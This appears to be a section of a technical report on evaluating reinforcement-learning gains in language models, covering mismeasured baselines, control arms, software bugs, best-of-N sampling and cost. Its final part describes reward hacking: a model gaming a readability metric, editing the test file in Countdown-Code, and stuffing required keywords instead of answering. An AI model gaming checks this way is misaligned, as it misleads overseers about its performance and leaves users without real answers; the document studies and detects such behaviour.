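In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for mathematics. In most of them, the reported pre-RL score was well below what the model's developer or a standardised evaluation had measured for the same model. In several cases the shortfall was bigger than the claimed gain, so the post-RL model scored below the properly measured pre-RL model. They suspected causes such as poor prompt formats, code that missed correct answers in the output, and unsuitable temperatures or token limits.

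One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported a score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark before RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table shows what the paper's gains would be with a pre-RL score of 64.3% and unchanged post-RL scores.

| Reward used in training | Claimed gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 13.5 |
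| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

A commenter on the post objected that a better evaluation might raise the post-RL scores too. If it added 15 points to every model, before and after training, the gains would be unchanged. Testing this would require running both checkpoints through the same evaluation. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, none of the trained models from the papers had been released.

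The objection is sound in principle, but a flat 15-point rise seems unlikely here. It would put the model trained on correct answers at about 93%, whereas the three other RL-trained versions of the same base model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. A better evaluation probably helps the pre-RL model more, because RL has already taught the post-RL model to write answers in a form the scoring code can read. Still, this evidence is indirect, and the papers' gains are unverified but have not been shown to be false.

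Some of the higher baselines also came from prompts with worked examples, while some post-RL models got none. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that RL should beat a few examples in a prompt, since those require no training. That standard seems right for a claim that RL taught the model something new.

Where trained models were available, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested them and their starting models on the same evaluation, using the best settings for each. The table shows some of the scores before and after RL.

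| Starting model | RL-trained version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | 84.9 → 85.1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Oat-Zero | 51.7 → 73.5 | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | 64.3 → 76.5 | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |

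The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks almost entirely disappeared. Most other RL runs that started from R1-Distill did little better, though DeepScaleR was a clear exception. Gains of 12 to 22 points on MATH-500 are large and persisted under a careful evaluation, so Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that RL-trained methods bring no meaningful gains is broader than their own results support.

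The difference seems to lie in the starting model. R1-Distill had already learned from a larger model's worked solutions, while the Qwen models were raw base models with more of the basics left to learn. Qwen's downloadable instruction-tuned 7B model scored 82.9% on MATH-500, higher than any of the three RL-trained versions. A team that reports a large steerability gain from a raw base model should therefore also show the score of an instruction-tuned model from the same family.

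### What a better prompt achieves

For steerability, the obvious free alternative to RL is a better prompt. Chang and colleagues tried eight prompting strategies on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

- a vague request, such as making the text "higher-quality", as a deliberately weak comparison
- a direct request that names the attributes to change
- a request for proposed edits first and the rewrite afterwards
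- a list of specific edits, such as combining short sentences, without naming the attributes
- the direct request together with the list of edits
- three of these (the direct request, the proposed edits and the combination) with an added "negative prompt", an order to change nothing else even if the result sounds awkward

Their main tests used the direct request with the negative prompt by default, which gave a median miscalibration of 0.667. Adding the list of edits and removing the negative prompt lowered it to 0.444, close to the 0.455 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the default prompt. On this one measure, a better prompt therefore helped about as much as making the model almost nine times as large.

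Side effects were much harder to reduce. Orthogonality stayed high under every strategy, although adding the negative prompt to the direct request lowered it somewhat. The negative prompt may involve a trade-off, because a model told to change nothing else probably makes smaller edits, which reduces side effects but leaves more of the requested change undone.

The list of edits is a particularly useful baseline for RL because a model can learn the same edits from an RL reward. Some of them directly change the Flesch-Kincaid grade, such as joining short sentences, which raises it. Chang and colleagues extracted the edits from the same Llama model's proposals, so the model could already produce some of them before RL and only needed a prompt to use them.

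These results can't be compared directly with the RL results. The prompting test used four attributes, requests to change three of them at once, and medians, while the RL test used two attributes, mostly requests to change one, and means. A proper comparison would run both checkpoints on the same test set with both the default prompt and the best prompt found on the development set. If the pre-RL model with the best prompt matches the post-RL model with the default one, RL has removed the need for users to write a better prompt. If the post-RL model is well ahead even when both use the best prompt, RL has improved controllability beyond what prompting could achieve.

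The search for a good prompt should include worked examples, which none of the eight strategies used. In the SteerEval experiments described earlier, three examples helped Llama 3.1 considerably with the most specific language requests.

### Control arms

To find out which part of the training produced the gain, a team needs control arms. The table lists the most useful ones.

| Control arm | What the main run's lead over it shows |
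|---|---|
| Supervised training on good outputs for the same prompts | What RL adds to imitation |
| Preference training on the same prompts | What RL adds to learning from fixed pairs of outputs |
| RL with a random reward | What the content of the reward adds |
| RL with a format-only reward | What RL adds beyond tidier outputs |
| RL with part of the reward removed | What that part contributes |

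#### Supervised and preference training

The training outputs for a supervised or preference arm should come from the pre-RL model. If a stronger model writes them, the arm also measures what can be learned from that model. Pyatkin and colleagues found that GRPO outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, when both used the same prompts and starting models. But the DPO pairs came from five other models, so the two arms differed in whose outputs they learned from as well as in the algorithm. Each pair also needed one output that met every constraint. The five models produced such an output on only 6% to 26% of prompts, and a prompt on which all five failed yielded no pair. GRPO could still learn from that prompt if the model being trained met some of its constraints.

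#### Random and inverted rewards

In the contamination study *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues define three kinds of uninformative or misleading reward. A random reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. An inverted reward gives credit only for wrong answers. The third kind gives credit for matching the model's own most common answer when that answer is wrong.

For a graded reward like steering error, shuffling the rewards among the outputs sampled for each prompt would work better than tossing a coin, because the rewards keep the same spread as in the main run but have no connection to what each output did. Inverting the reward is a useful check on the test. If rewarding larger steering errors also raises the test score, the test is measuring something other than steering.

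Training with a random reward can change a model's average behaviour. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested several algorithms on a choice between two actions with the same expected reward. REINFORCE, the standard simple method, left the model unchanged on average, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model already preferred. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards, combined with GRPO's limits on each update, mainly change how varied the outputs are. In rewriting tasks, such drift could make an already common habit, such as copying the source, more common.

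The random arm therefore has to use the same algorithm as the main run. Chang and colleagues' algorithm omits the limits on each update, so random-reward results from GRPO are weak evidence of how their model would have behaved with random rewards. Subtracting the random arm's gain gives only an approximate correction, because the drift may be weaker when a real reward is pushing the model in a different direction.

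#### Format-only and partial rewards

For rewriting, a format-only reward could be given to any on-topic rewrite that has no preamble and isn't a copy of the source. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pre-RL model sometimes returned the source unchanged. A model that only stopped copying might therefore lower its steering error without getting any better at judging how much to change.

Chang and colleagues ran no random or format-only arm, but they did train with parts of the reward. The full reward reduced the average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. Rewarding low miscalibration alone reduced it only to 0.210, and rewarding low orthogonality alone raised it to 0.386. The increase shows that RL on these prompts doesn't automatically lower steering error, so most of the improvement must depend on what the reward measured.

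#### Equal compute

Two arms given the same number of updates can use different amounts of computation. Chang and colleagues sampled 64 rewrites for every training prompt and trained on 16 of them, whereas supervised training needs no sampling during the run. If RL beats a supervised arm that used a tenth of the computation, the extra computation might explain the lead. The team can give the supervised arm the same total computation, for instance by sampling more outputs beforehand and keeping only the best.

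### When the control arm is broken

A control arm can be run as badly as a baseline. The clearest case comes from work on mathematics that mixes supervised training and RL in one stage. Several papers reported that mixing beats the usual order of supervised training followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the apparent advantage to two software bugs that weakened the supervised arm.

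The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, developers often split each batch into small pieces and add up the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) before updating the model. When part of the work ran on the computer's main processor, DeepSpeed used only the gradients from the first piece. With eight pieces per batch, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect.

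The other bug was in how a program called OpenRLHF averaged the training loss. It averaged within each piece and then averaged the results, so a piece with 100 tokens counted as much as one with 900. Each token in the shorter piece therefore counted nine times as much as a token in the longer one.

| Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
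| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without either bug | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug affected only the baseline they were compared with. Poor tuning did as much harm in another paper, which trained its supervised arm with a learning rate ten times lower. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that arm and got a score of 48.3, which better settings raised to 53.8.

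With the bugs fixed, supervised training followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. A shortened version with 50 RL steps instead of 500 scored 55.6. The shortened version used about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, while two of the mixed methods used 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹, so extra computation can't explain its lead over those two.

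On Llama 3.1, Limozin and colleagues report a much larger lead of 22.2 points, but the settings were not matched, because the closest rival's score comes from its own paper, which used a different chat template. They reran two other mixed methods themselves, and these trailed by even more, so the template is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But rerunning a rival's method has risks too. On Qwen, their single run of one method, LUFFY, averaged 46.3, compared with the 50.1 its developers had reported.

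The DeepSpeed bug may also have affected the main steerability experiment. Chang and colleagues trained with DeepSpeed, kept part of the work on the CPU and split their batches into pieces, which is the combination that triggers the bug. Whether it affected their experiment depends on which version of DeepSpeed they used, since the bug entered the library in September 2024. If it did, it harmed the RL run but not the baseline model, so the reported gain is more likely to be too small than too large.

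Neither bug caused a crash or an error message. Limozin and colleagues found them by training the same model in two independent programs and comparing the results. The DeepSpeed bug also showed up during training as unusually small gradients. A team can make the same comparison on a short stretch of training before running the full set of control arms.

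## Comparing with best-of-N sampling

A post-RL model can beat the pre-RL model under matched settings even when the pre-RL model would have produced the same outputs given several attempts. Best-of-N sampling tests for this by drawing N outputs from the pre-RL model and using a selector to pick the best one.

A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking RL doesn't create new outputs. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the pre-RL model needs to match one attempt by the post-RL model. For example, the earlier rewrite joined 20 sentences in pairs with semicolons. If the pre-RL model makes each of the ten joins 30% of the time, independently, it makes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate for each join to 90%, the model makes all ten in 35% of its outputs. Users would almost never have seen the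 full rewrite before RL, even though each join was common.

### Oracle and proxy selectors

The result of best-of-N sampling depends on how the best output is selected. An oracle selector ranks outputs by the test metric itself, so its score is the upper limit for any selector on the same outputs. A proxy selector ranks them by something else, such as a reward model, a judge model or a majority vote. Its score shows what a user could get from a deployed product.

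Counting any correct sample as a success and taking a majority vote can give opposite impressions of the same training run. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used RL to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. When any correct sample counted, the pre-RL models often needed 16 or 32 samples to match what the post-RL models achieved with one or two, and the gap had narrowed substantially by 256 samples. But a majority vote over 32 samples improved the pre-RL models only slightly over a single answer. The correct answers were among the samples but weren't the most common, so voting didn't select them. RL raised one Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on a standard question set from 21.4% to 34.1%, a much larger gain than voting gave.

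Whether an oracle is practical for steerability depends on the request. A program can count words while the user waits, so a company could deploy the oracle as a selector for "at most 100 words". An oracle is less clearly practical for "Make this slightly harder to read", because the selector that Chang and colleagues used is given the target's exact coordinates, which a real product would have to estimate from the user's words. For warmth or politeness, a product would probably need a judge model. Majority voting doesn't help with rewriting because two rewrites are almost never identical.

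Oracle selection can also improve scores by chance. The model in the earlier example writes at a random level of formality, whatever the request. If the target is 0.5, a single output misses by 0.25 on average, but the best of 16 misses by only 0.03. This improvement comes entirely from selection, and the model is still not steerable. Developers can check for this effect by running the selector on outputs that the model wrote for a different request about the same text. If those score nearly as well, best-of-N is mostly exploiting random variation.

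Best-of-N selection, like RL, can exploit a flawed metric. The highest of 128 scores may belong to an output that the metric overrates, so developers should rescore the selected outputs with an independent measure, as they would the post-RL model's outputs.

### Estimating the curve

The obvious way to measure best-of-16 is to draw 16 outputs for each request and record the best score. This wastes information, because the same 16 outputs also contain many smaller sets. A better method is to draw $M$ outputs, with $M$ at least as large as $N$, and average the best score over every possible set of $N$ among them. There is no need to list the sets. If $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(M)}$ are the scores in ascending order, the average is

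$$\widehat{\text{best-of-}N} = \sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\, s_{(i)}$$

The $i$-th score is the best in a set only when the other $N-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ scores below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ ways to choose them. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws.

Suppose four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and $N$ is 2. There are six possible pairs. The score 0.4 is the best in one of them, 0.6 in two and 0.9 in three, so the estimate is

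$$\frac{1(0.4) + 2(0.6) + 3(0.9)}{6} = 0.72$$

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) call this quantity max@k and use the same weights to train a model directly for best-of-N sampling.

If the metric is an error, developers should sort the outputs from largest error to smallest, so that the lowest error gets the highest rank. With a proxy selector, they should rank the outputs by the proxy but use the outputs' test scores in the sum. They should break ties at random.

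For pass/fail scores, the formula reduces to the usual estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples succeeds. If $c$ of the $M$ outputs pass, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{M-c}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}$$

Plugging the pass rate $c/M$ into $1-(1-c/M)^k$ gives estimates of pass@$k$ that are too low. If one of 20 outputs passes, a random set of ten of them contains it half the time, so the correct estimate of pass@10 is 50%, but the formula gives 40%.

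The estimate gets noisier as $N$ approaches $M$. At $N = M$, there is only one set, and the formula returns its best score. A team that wants a reliable figure for best-of-64 should draw a few hundred outputs per request if it can.

### Why an average isn't enough

The pre-RL model's average pass rate is not enough to predict best-of-N without sampling, because models with the same average can have different best-of-N pass rates, as the table shows. Model A passes 5% of the time on every request. Model B passes 10% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest, so both average 5%.

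| N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 16 | 56% | 41% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

If the post-RL model passes half the requests with one output each, Model A matches it at N = 14, whereas Model B never quite does, even though the two have the same average pass rate. Real models fall somewhere in between, with pass rates that vary a lot from one request to the next, so developers need to measure how the share of requests passed changes with N.

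It also helps to publish pass rates for each request. Requests where the pre-RL model always failed and the post-RL model succeeds are candidates for a new ability, and the team can draw several hundred more pre-RL samples on just those requests. The extra samples are useful because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In the factual-recall experiments, RL corrected 6% to 13% of the questions that the pre-RL model got wrong in all 128 samples. Yang and colleagues think that the models already encoded some of these facts but almost never produced them.

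### How far selection moves the model

Best-of-N also changes the distribution of outputs that a user receives. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is at most

$$\text{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.86 nats at N = 128, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. It is exact when every individual output is very improbable and no two outputs tie, conditions that long rewrites with a graded score nearly meet. In other cases it is only an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives bounds that account for the probabilities of individual outputs.

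The difference can be large. If a model always copies the source, all 16 samples are identical, so picking the best one changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. With a pass/fail selector and a 5% pass rate, the divergence for best-of-16 is only 1.01 nats, because the selector doesn't rank outputs within the passing or failing group.

The formula helps judge whether RL changed the model more than its gain required. A team can estimate the post-RL model's divergence from the pre-RL model by sampling outputs from the post-RL model and averaging the log of each whole output's probability under the post-RL model divided by its probability under the pre-RL model. Suppose the post-RL model scores the same as best-of-16 but is 20 nats from the pre-RL model. Best-of-16 reached that score with at most 1.84 nats, so most of what RL changed was unnecessary for the score. Some of the extra change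 may be harmless, such as a different choice of synonyms, but a gap this large is a good reason to look for damage elsewhere.

Best-of-N sampling can multiply the probability of any one output by at most N, a limit that RL doesn't have. In the semicolon example, RL made the full rewrite about 59,000 times more likely, which best-of-128 could not do.

### Best-of-N with four attributes

Chang and colleagues evaluated best-of-N sampling on their main four-attribute rewriting test. For each request, they drew up to 128 rewrites from Llama 3.1 8B and used an oracle selector to keep the one with the lowest steering error.

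With four rewrites, the median steering error was 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single output from GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model released in 2025. Best-of-4 also had lower median orthogonality than any single-output model, 0.673 compared with 0.718 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Only the small model got four attempts and a selector that knew the target, so these results don't mean it is more steerable than GPT-4.1. But they show that it could already produce some rewrites with fewer side effects in just four attempts.

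Beyond N = 4, each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031. There are five doublings between 4 and 128, so the error at best-of-128 must have been at least about 0.25, which is large for 128 times the sampling.

The number of attributes probably explains part of this. If outputs were scattered at random around the target in a goal space with $d$ axes, the distance to the nearest of N outputs would shrink roughly as $N^{-1/d}$. Doubling N would halve the error with one axis but cut it by only 16% with four. A 16% cut from an error of 0.404 would be about 0.064, twice the largest improvement Chang and colleagues saw. One likely reason the observed improvements were smaller is that the model's rewrites of a text resemble each other and share the same side effects. If every rewrite that is harder to read is also more formal, drawing more of them won't produce one that is harder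 to read but no more formal.

The number of attributes affects how strong a baseline best-of-N is for RL. A post-RL model that matches best-of-16 may have achieved very little if the test has one attribute, and might still have a high error if it has four.

### What the sampling settings hide

Best-of-N can only find outputs that the sampling settings allow. Chang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with a min-p setting of 0.2, which removes every token whose probability is less than a fifth of the most probable token's. This keeps the text fluent, but it makes some outputs impossible to sample, no matter how large N is.

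Suppose that at the end of a clause, the model gives a full stop a probability of 60%, a comma 25%, a semicolon 10% and a dash 5%. The cut-off is a fifth of 60%, or 12%, so only the full stop and the comma can be sampled, and the model will never write a semicolon there, however many samples are drawn.

Temperature has a gentler effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Without any cut-off, the semicolon's probability falls from 10% to 2.3%, so the model needs more than four times as many attempts to produce it. Best-of-N benefits from variety, so a temperature that suits single outputs is often too low for it.

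Chang and colleagues generated the outputs for their RL run with the same settings, which makes the comparison fair but complicates claims about new abilities. At first, the run in this example couldn't have rewarded a semicolon at that point either. But each weight update shifts the probabilities of many tokens, and one of these shifts could lift the semicolon above the cut-off. The post-RL model would then write texts that the pre-RL model could not produce at any N under these settings, but could have produced without the cut-off.

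Before claiming that RL created something new, a team should therefore repeat best-of-N without the cut-off and at several temperatures. These wider settings will also produce more garbled text, and an oracle that selects only on reading grade may well choose it, so the team has to check for unrelated or broken rewrites before the selection.

Chang and colleagues also applied a small frequency penalty, which makes the model less likely to repeat words and could slightly raise lexical diversity, one of the attributes under test. For N = 1, they always took the most probable token, so both the settings and N change between N = 1 and N = 4 on their curve. Using the same settings for every N would avoid this.

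### Plotting both models

Developers should plot best-of-N scores for both the pre-RL and post-RL checkpoints, with N on a logarithmic scale and the same selector and token limit throughout. Comparing a single post-RL output with the pre-RL curve is incomplete because users can sample repeatedly from the post-RL model too.

For example, suppose the pre-RL model's average error falls from 0.30 with one output to 0.18 with the best of 16, while the post-RL model's falls from 0.20 to 0.19. A company that generates only one output per prompt should deploy the post-RL model, but one that can generate 16 and has a good selector should probably keep the pre-RL model. The post-RL model gains little from extra outputs because they are so alike, and a test with one output per prompt doesn't reveal this loss of variety.

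The plot also summarizes the gain as one number, the N at which the pre-RL model matches a single post-RL output. In this example, that N is between 1 and 16. Developers should report it for both the oracle and whichever proxy they could deploy, because selecting with the proxy will usually take more samples and may never match the post-RL output.

### Do the curves cross?

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether the pre-RL model overtakes the post-RL model at large N. Almost all of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks scored by pass@k. None of the experiments below tests steerability.

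*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises the result behind the dispute. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RL raised pass@1 on reasoning problems, but that the starting model solved more problems when each model had hundreds of attempts per problem. On two mathematics benchmarks, at most 1% of the problems were solved only by the post-RL model, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Many researchers concluded that RL "sharpens" a model, making it more reliable at what it can already do without teaching it anything new.

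Later experiments with Qwen models have found both patterns. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search tool. The search-tool figures are for questions where the second search depends on the result of the first.

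| Experiment | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagirov and colleagues | Programming | 21.1% → 25.7% | 54.1% → 51.6% (k = 128) |
| Verma | Mathematics | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (k = 64) |
| Zhai and colleagues | Two-step search | 36.3% → 33.5% | 77% → 81% (k = 64) |

#### One problem in thirty

The mathematics test had only 30 problems. The pre-RL model solved 20 of them within 64 attempts and the post-RL model solved 19, a difference that a single lucky or unlucky sample could explain. Verma nevertheless calls the result decisive for this setup and cancelled a longer training run because of it.

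The post-RL model solved none of the ten problems that the pre-RL model had failed to solve. With only ten problems, however, its true success rate on such problems could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems are too few for a tight estimate, and that longer training with more varied tasks might give a different answer.

The programming result is somewhat better supported because the same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, where pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 26.8% and pass@128 fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. These drops are small compared with the gains in pass@1.

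#### When RL pulls ahead

In the search experiment, the RL model did slightly worse than the pre-RL model with one attempt, overtook it at about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model can do. They measure this with PASS@(k,T), which extends pass@k by adding T, the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt. T matters because some questions need two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must identify the director before searching for their nationality, which it can't do in separate one-search attempts, however many it gets.

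The evidence for the larger claim is weak. Of 100 questions, the post-RL model solved five that the pre-RL model didn't, and failed one that the pre-RL model solved. If neither model were better, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Each model also solved three mathematics problems that the other didn't, although the RL run contained no mathematics, so it is normal for the two models to differ on a few problems.

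Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't answer a question "at any sampling budget", the phrase Zhai and colleagues use. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 64 more than half the time. Their analysis of how the model changed suggests that RL mainly shifted probability towards search and reasoning strategies that the pre-RL model already had.

The comparison with supervised training is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 training problems failed on nine two-step questions that the RL model solved, and solved only one that the RL model failed. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The supervised model also tried fewer distinct searches per question, about 15 on average, compared with 46 for the RL model. A team that worries about losing variety should therefore plot the curve for its supervised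 control arm too.

The starting checkpoint may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL applied after supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered pass@32. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 considerably. Two teams could therefore use the same RL method and disagree about whether it improves pass@k at large k because one of them started from an earlier checkpoint.

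#### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang's own experiments suggest that pass@k comparisons can mistake something mundane for ability. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an answer that hits the token limit scores zero. Yang compared 20 publicly released RL models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, and split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

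- finishing, or answering before the tokens run out
- reliability, or being right once finished
- reach, or solving problems that the other model finished eight times and got wrong every time

If the pre-RL model finishes a share $f_0$ of its answers and gets a share $r_0$ of those right, its score is $f_0 r_0$. Leaving reach aside, the change in score after RL is

$$f_1 r_1 - f_0 r_0 = \underbrace{(f_1 - f_0)\,r_1}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_0\,(r_1 - r_0)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

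For example, if RL raises the share of finished answers from 60% to 90% and accuracy on finished answers from 70% to 72%, the score rises from 42.0% to 64.8%. Finishing more answers accounts for 21.6 of the 22.8 points, so most of the apparent improvement in physics comes from the model learning to write shorter answers.

Measuring reach requires correcting for luck. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 17% of the time, so some problems will seem newly solvable after RL even though the pre-RL model could already solve them. The post-RL model can also fail by chance on problems it can solve, so Yang subtracts the pre-RL model's score on problems that the post-RL model got wrong all eight times.

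With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a post-RL model had solved, and just 3.5% held up after resampling or reading the answers.

Yang's results concern where single-attempt gains come from, and eight attempts are too few to show how the curves behave when k is in the hundreds. The results also show that a tight token limit can handicap the pre-RL model on all N attempts. A steerability test that asks for long documents could have the same problem.

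The evidence that the curves converge is much stronger than the evidence that they cross. In the factual-recall experiments, the gap narrowed steadily as k grew, and the reported crossings in either direction amount to a few points. In rewriting, the pre-RL model may need a larger k to catch up, because the score is graded and an output has to hit several targets at once. In Chang and colleagues' two-attribute experiment, a single post-RL output had a lower average error than the best of 128 pre-RL outputs.

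### When training becomes cheaper

If best-of-N does match the post-RL model, the choice between them comes down to cost. Training is a large one-off expense, while best-of-N adds a small expense to every query. Let $C$ be the cost of the RL run, $c$ the cost of generating one output and $v$ the cost of scoring one. Training becomes cheaper once the number of queries exceeds

$$Q^* = \frac{C}{(N-1)\,c + N v}$$

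The cost of reading the prompt cancels out, because both methods can read it once per query.

Chang and colleagues sampled 64 rewrites for each of 3,072 training prompts, or about 197,000 rewrites per pass through the data. Suppose that updating the weights cost as much again and that one pass was enough. The run would then cost as much as generating about 393,000 rewrites, and the break-even points would be:

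| N | Free scoring, such as a word count | Scoring that costs as much as generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 131,000 queries | 56,000 queries |
| 16 | 26,000 queries | 13,000 queries |
| 128 | 3,100 queries | 1,500 queries |

N should be the number of samples at which the pre-RL model, using a selector that the company can deploy, matches a single post-RL output. Using N = 128 when the pre-RL model catches up at N = 4 would overstate the advantage of training about 40-fold. The training cost should also include failed runs and the search for good settings, which often cost more than the final run.

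For pass/fail demands, best-of-N can stop at the first output that passes. With a 5% pass rate and a maximum of 16 attempts, this takes 11.2 attempts on average, 30% fewer than generating all 16. But the user waits longer because the attempts have to run one after another.

The two methods also work together. *KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on its RL-trained search agents, describes running several attempts in parallel and combining them. With three attempts, the trained agent did better than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on the company's own benchmark, and with ten it matched the more expensive Opus 4.6. A team that could use both methods should compare the cost of the post-RL model at its best N with that of the pre-RL model at its best N.

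Finally, RL is cheaper only if the trained model stays in use past the break-even point. A company with 500 rewriting requests a day would need 52 days to pass 26,000 queries. If it replaces the underlying model every month and has to repeat the RL run each time, best-of-16 stays cheaper.

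## Detecting gamed scores and damage to other abilities

Comparisons with matched baselines and best-of-N both assume that the test score is valid, and fresh prompts don't help when the reward and the test share a flawed metric. For example, a model could raise a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade by replacing every second full stop with a comma, which doubles the sentence length but only makes the punctuation worse. This works on any source text, so the score would rise on fresh prompts too.

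The remedy is to include at least one measure that played no part in training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a coding task. The model has to find an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and it can edit both the problem file and the file that tests its answer. The reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A second check, never used in training, determines whether the expression solves the original problem. An output counts as hacked if it passes the test but fails the second check.

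Instruction following has no exact second check like this, because no program can determine whether a recipe is good. Developers have to combine several imperfect checks instead.

### Higher compliance, worse answers

The main IFBench run raised the Tülu 3 model's score by 19.1 points. Pyatkin and colleagues then removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each checkpoint's replies answered the remaining text. The pre-RL model's replies got higher ratings on both IFEval and IFBench.

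In an extreme example they print, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also demands at least 972 words, at least five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model repeats the required words in bold and never attempts the problem. This repetition satisfies every constraint if it goes on long enough.

They also ran four general benchmarks before and after RL:

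| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests, rated by a judge model) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, though Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm slight. The other three benchmarks use questions with short, known answers, so a model can do well on them even if it no longer writes full replies to open requests. A team that ran only those three would have missed most of the damage.

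To limit the damage, they added a reward from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. A reply that earned some verifier reward gained 1 point if its preference score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30 and the IFEval score 86.1. The model kept 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench and 5.0 of the 11.1 gained on IFEval.

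Reward hacking may not explain all of the missing three-quarters of the IFBench gain. The second run sampled 8 outputs per prompt instead of the standard 16, and a preference model may give a good reply a lower score because the constraint makes it look odd. But the result suggests that much of the original gain was hard to achieve while also writing replies people would like.

### CALIF: rewarding replies that still fit the request

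Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with five model setups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each reply answered the request (response quality) from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over the five setups, including results for CALIF, the researchers' modified reward.

| | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.98% | 4.51 |
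| RL with the verifier reward | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| RL with CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

They use Bayes' rule to explain what the verifier reward leaves out. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the reply, then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor measures whether the reply meets the constraints. The second, which the verifier reward omits, measures whether it is a plausible reply to the request at all.

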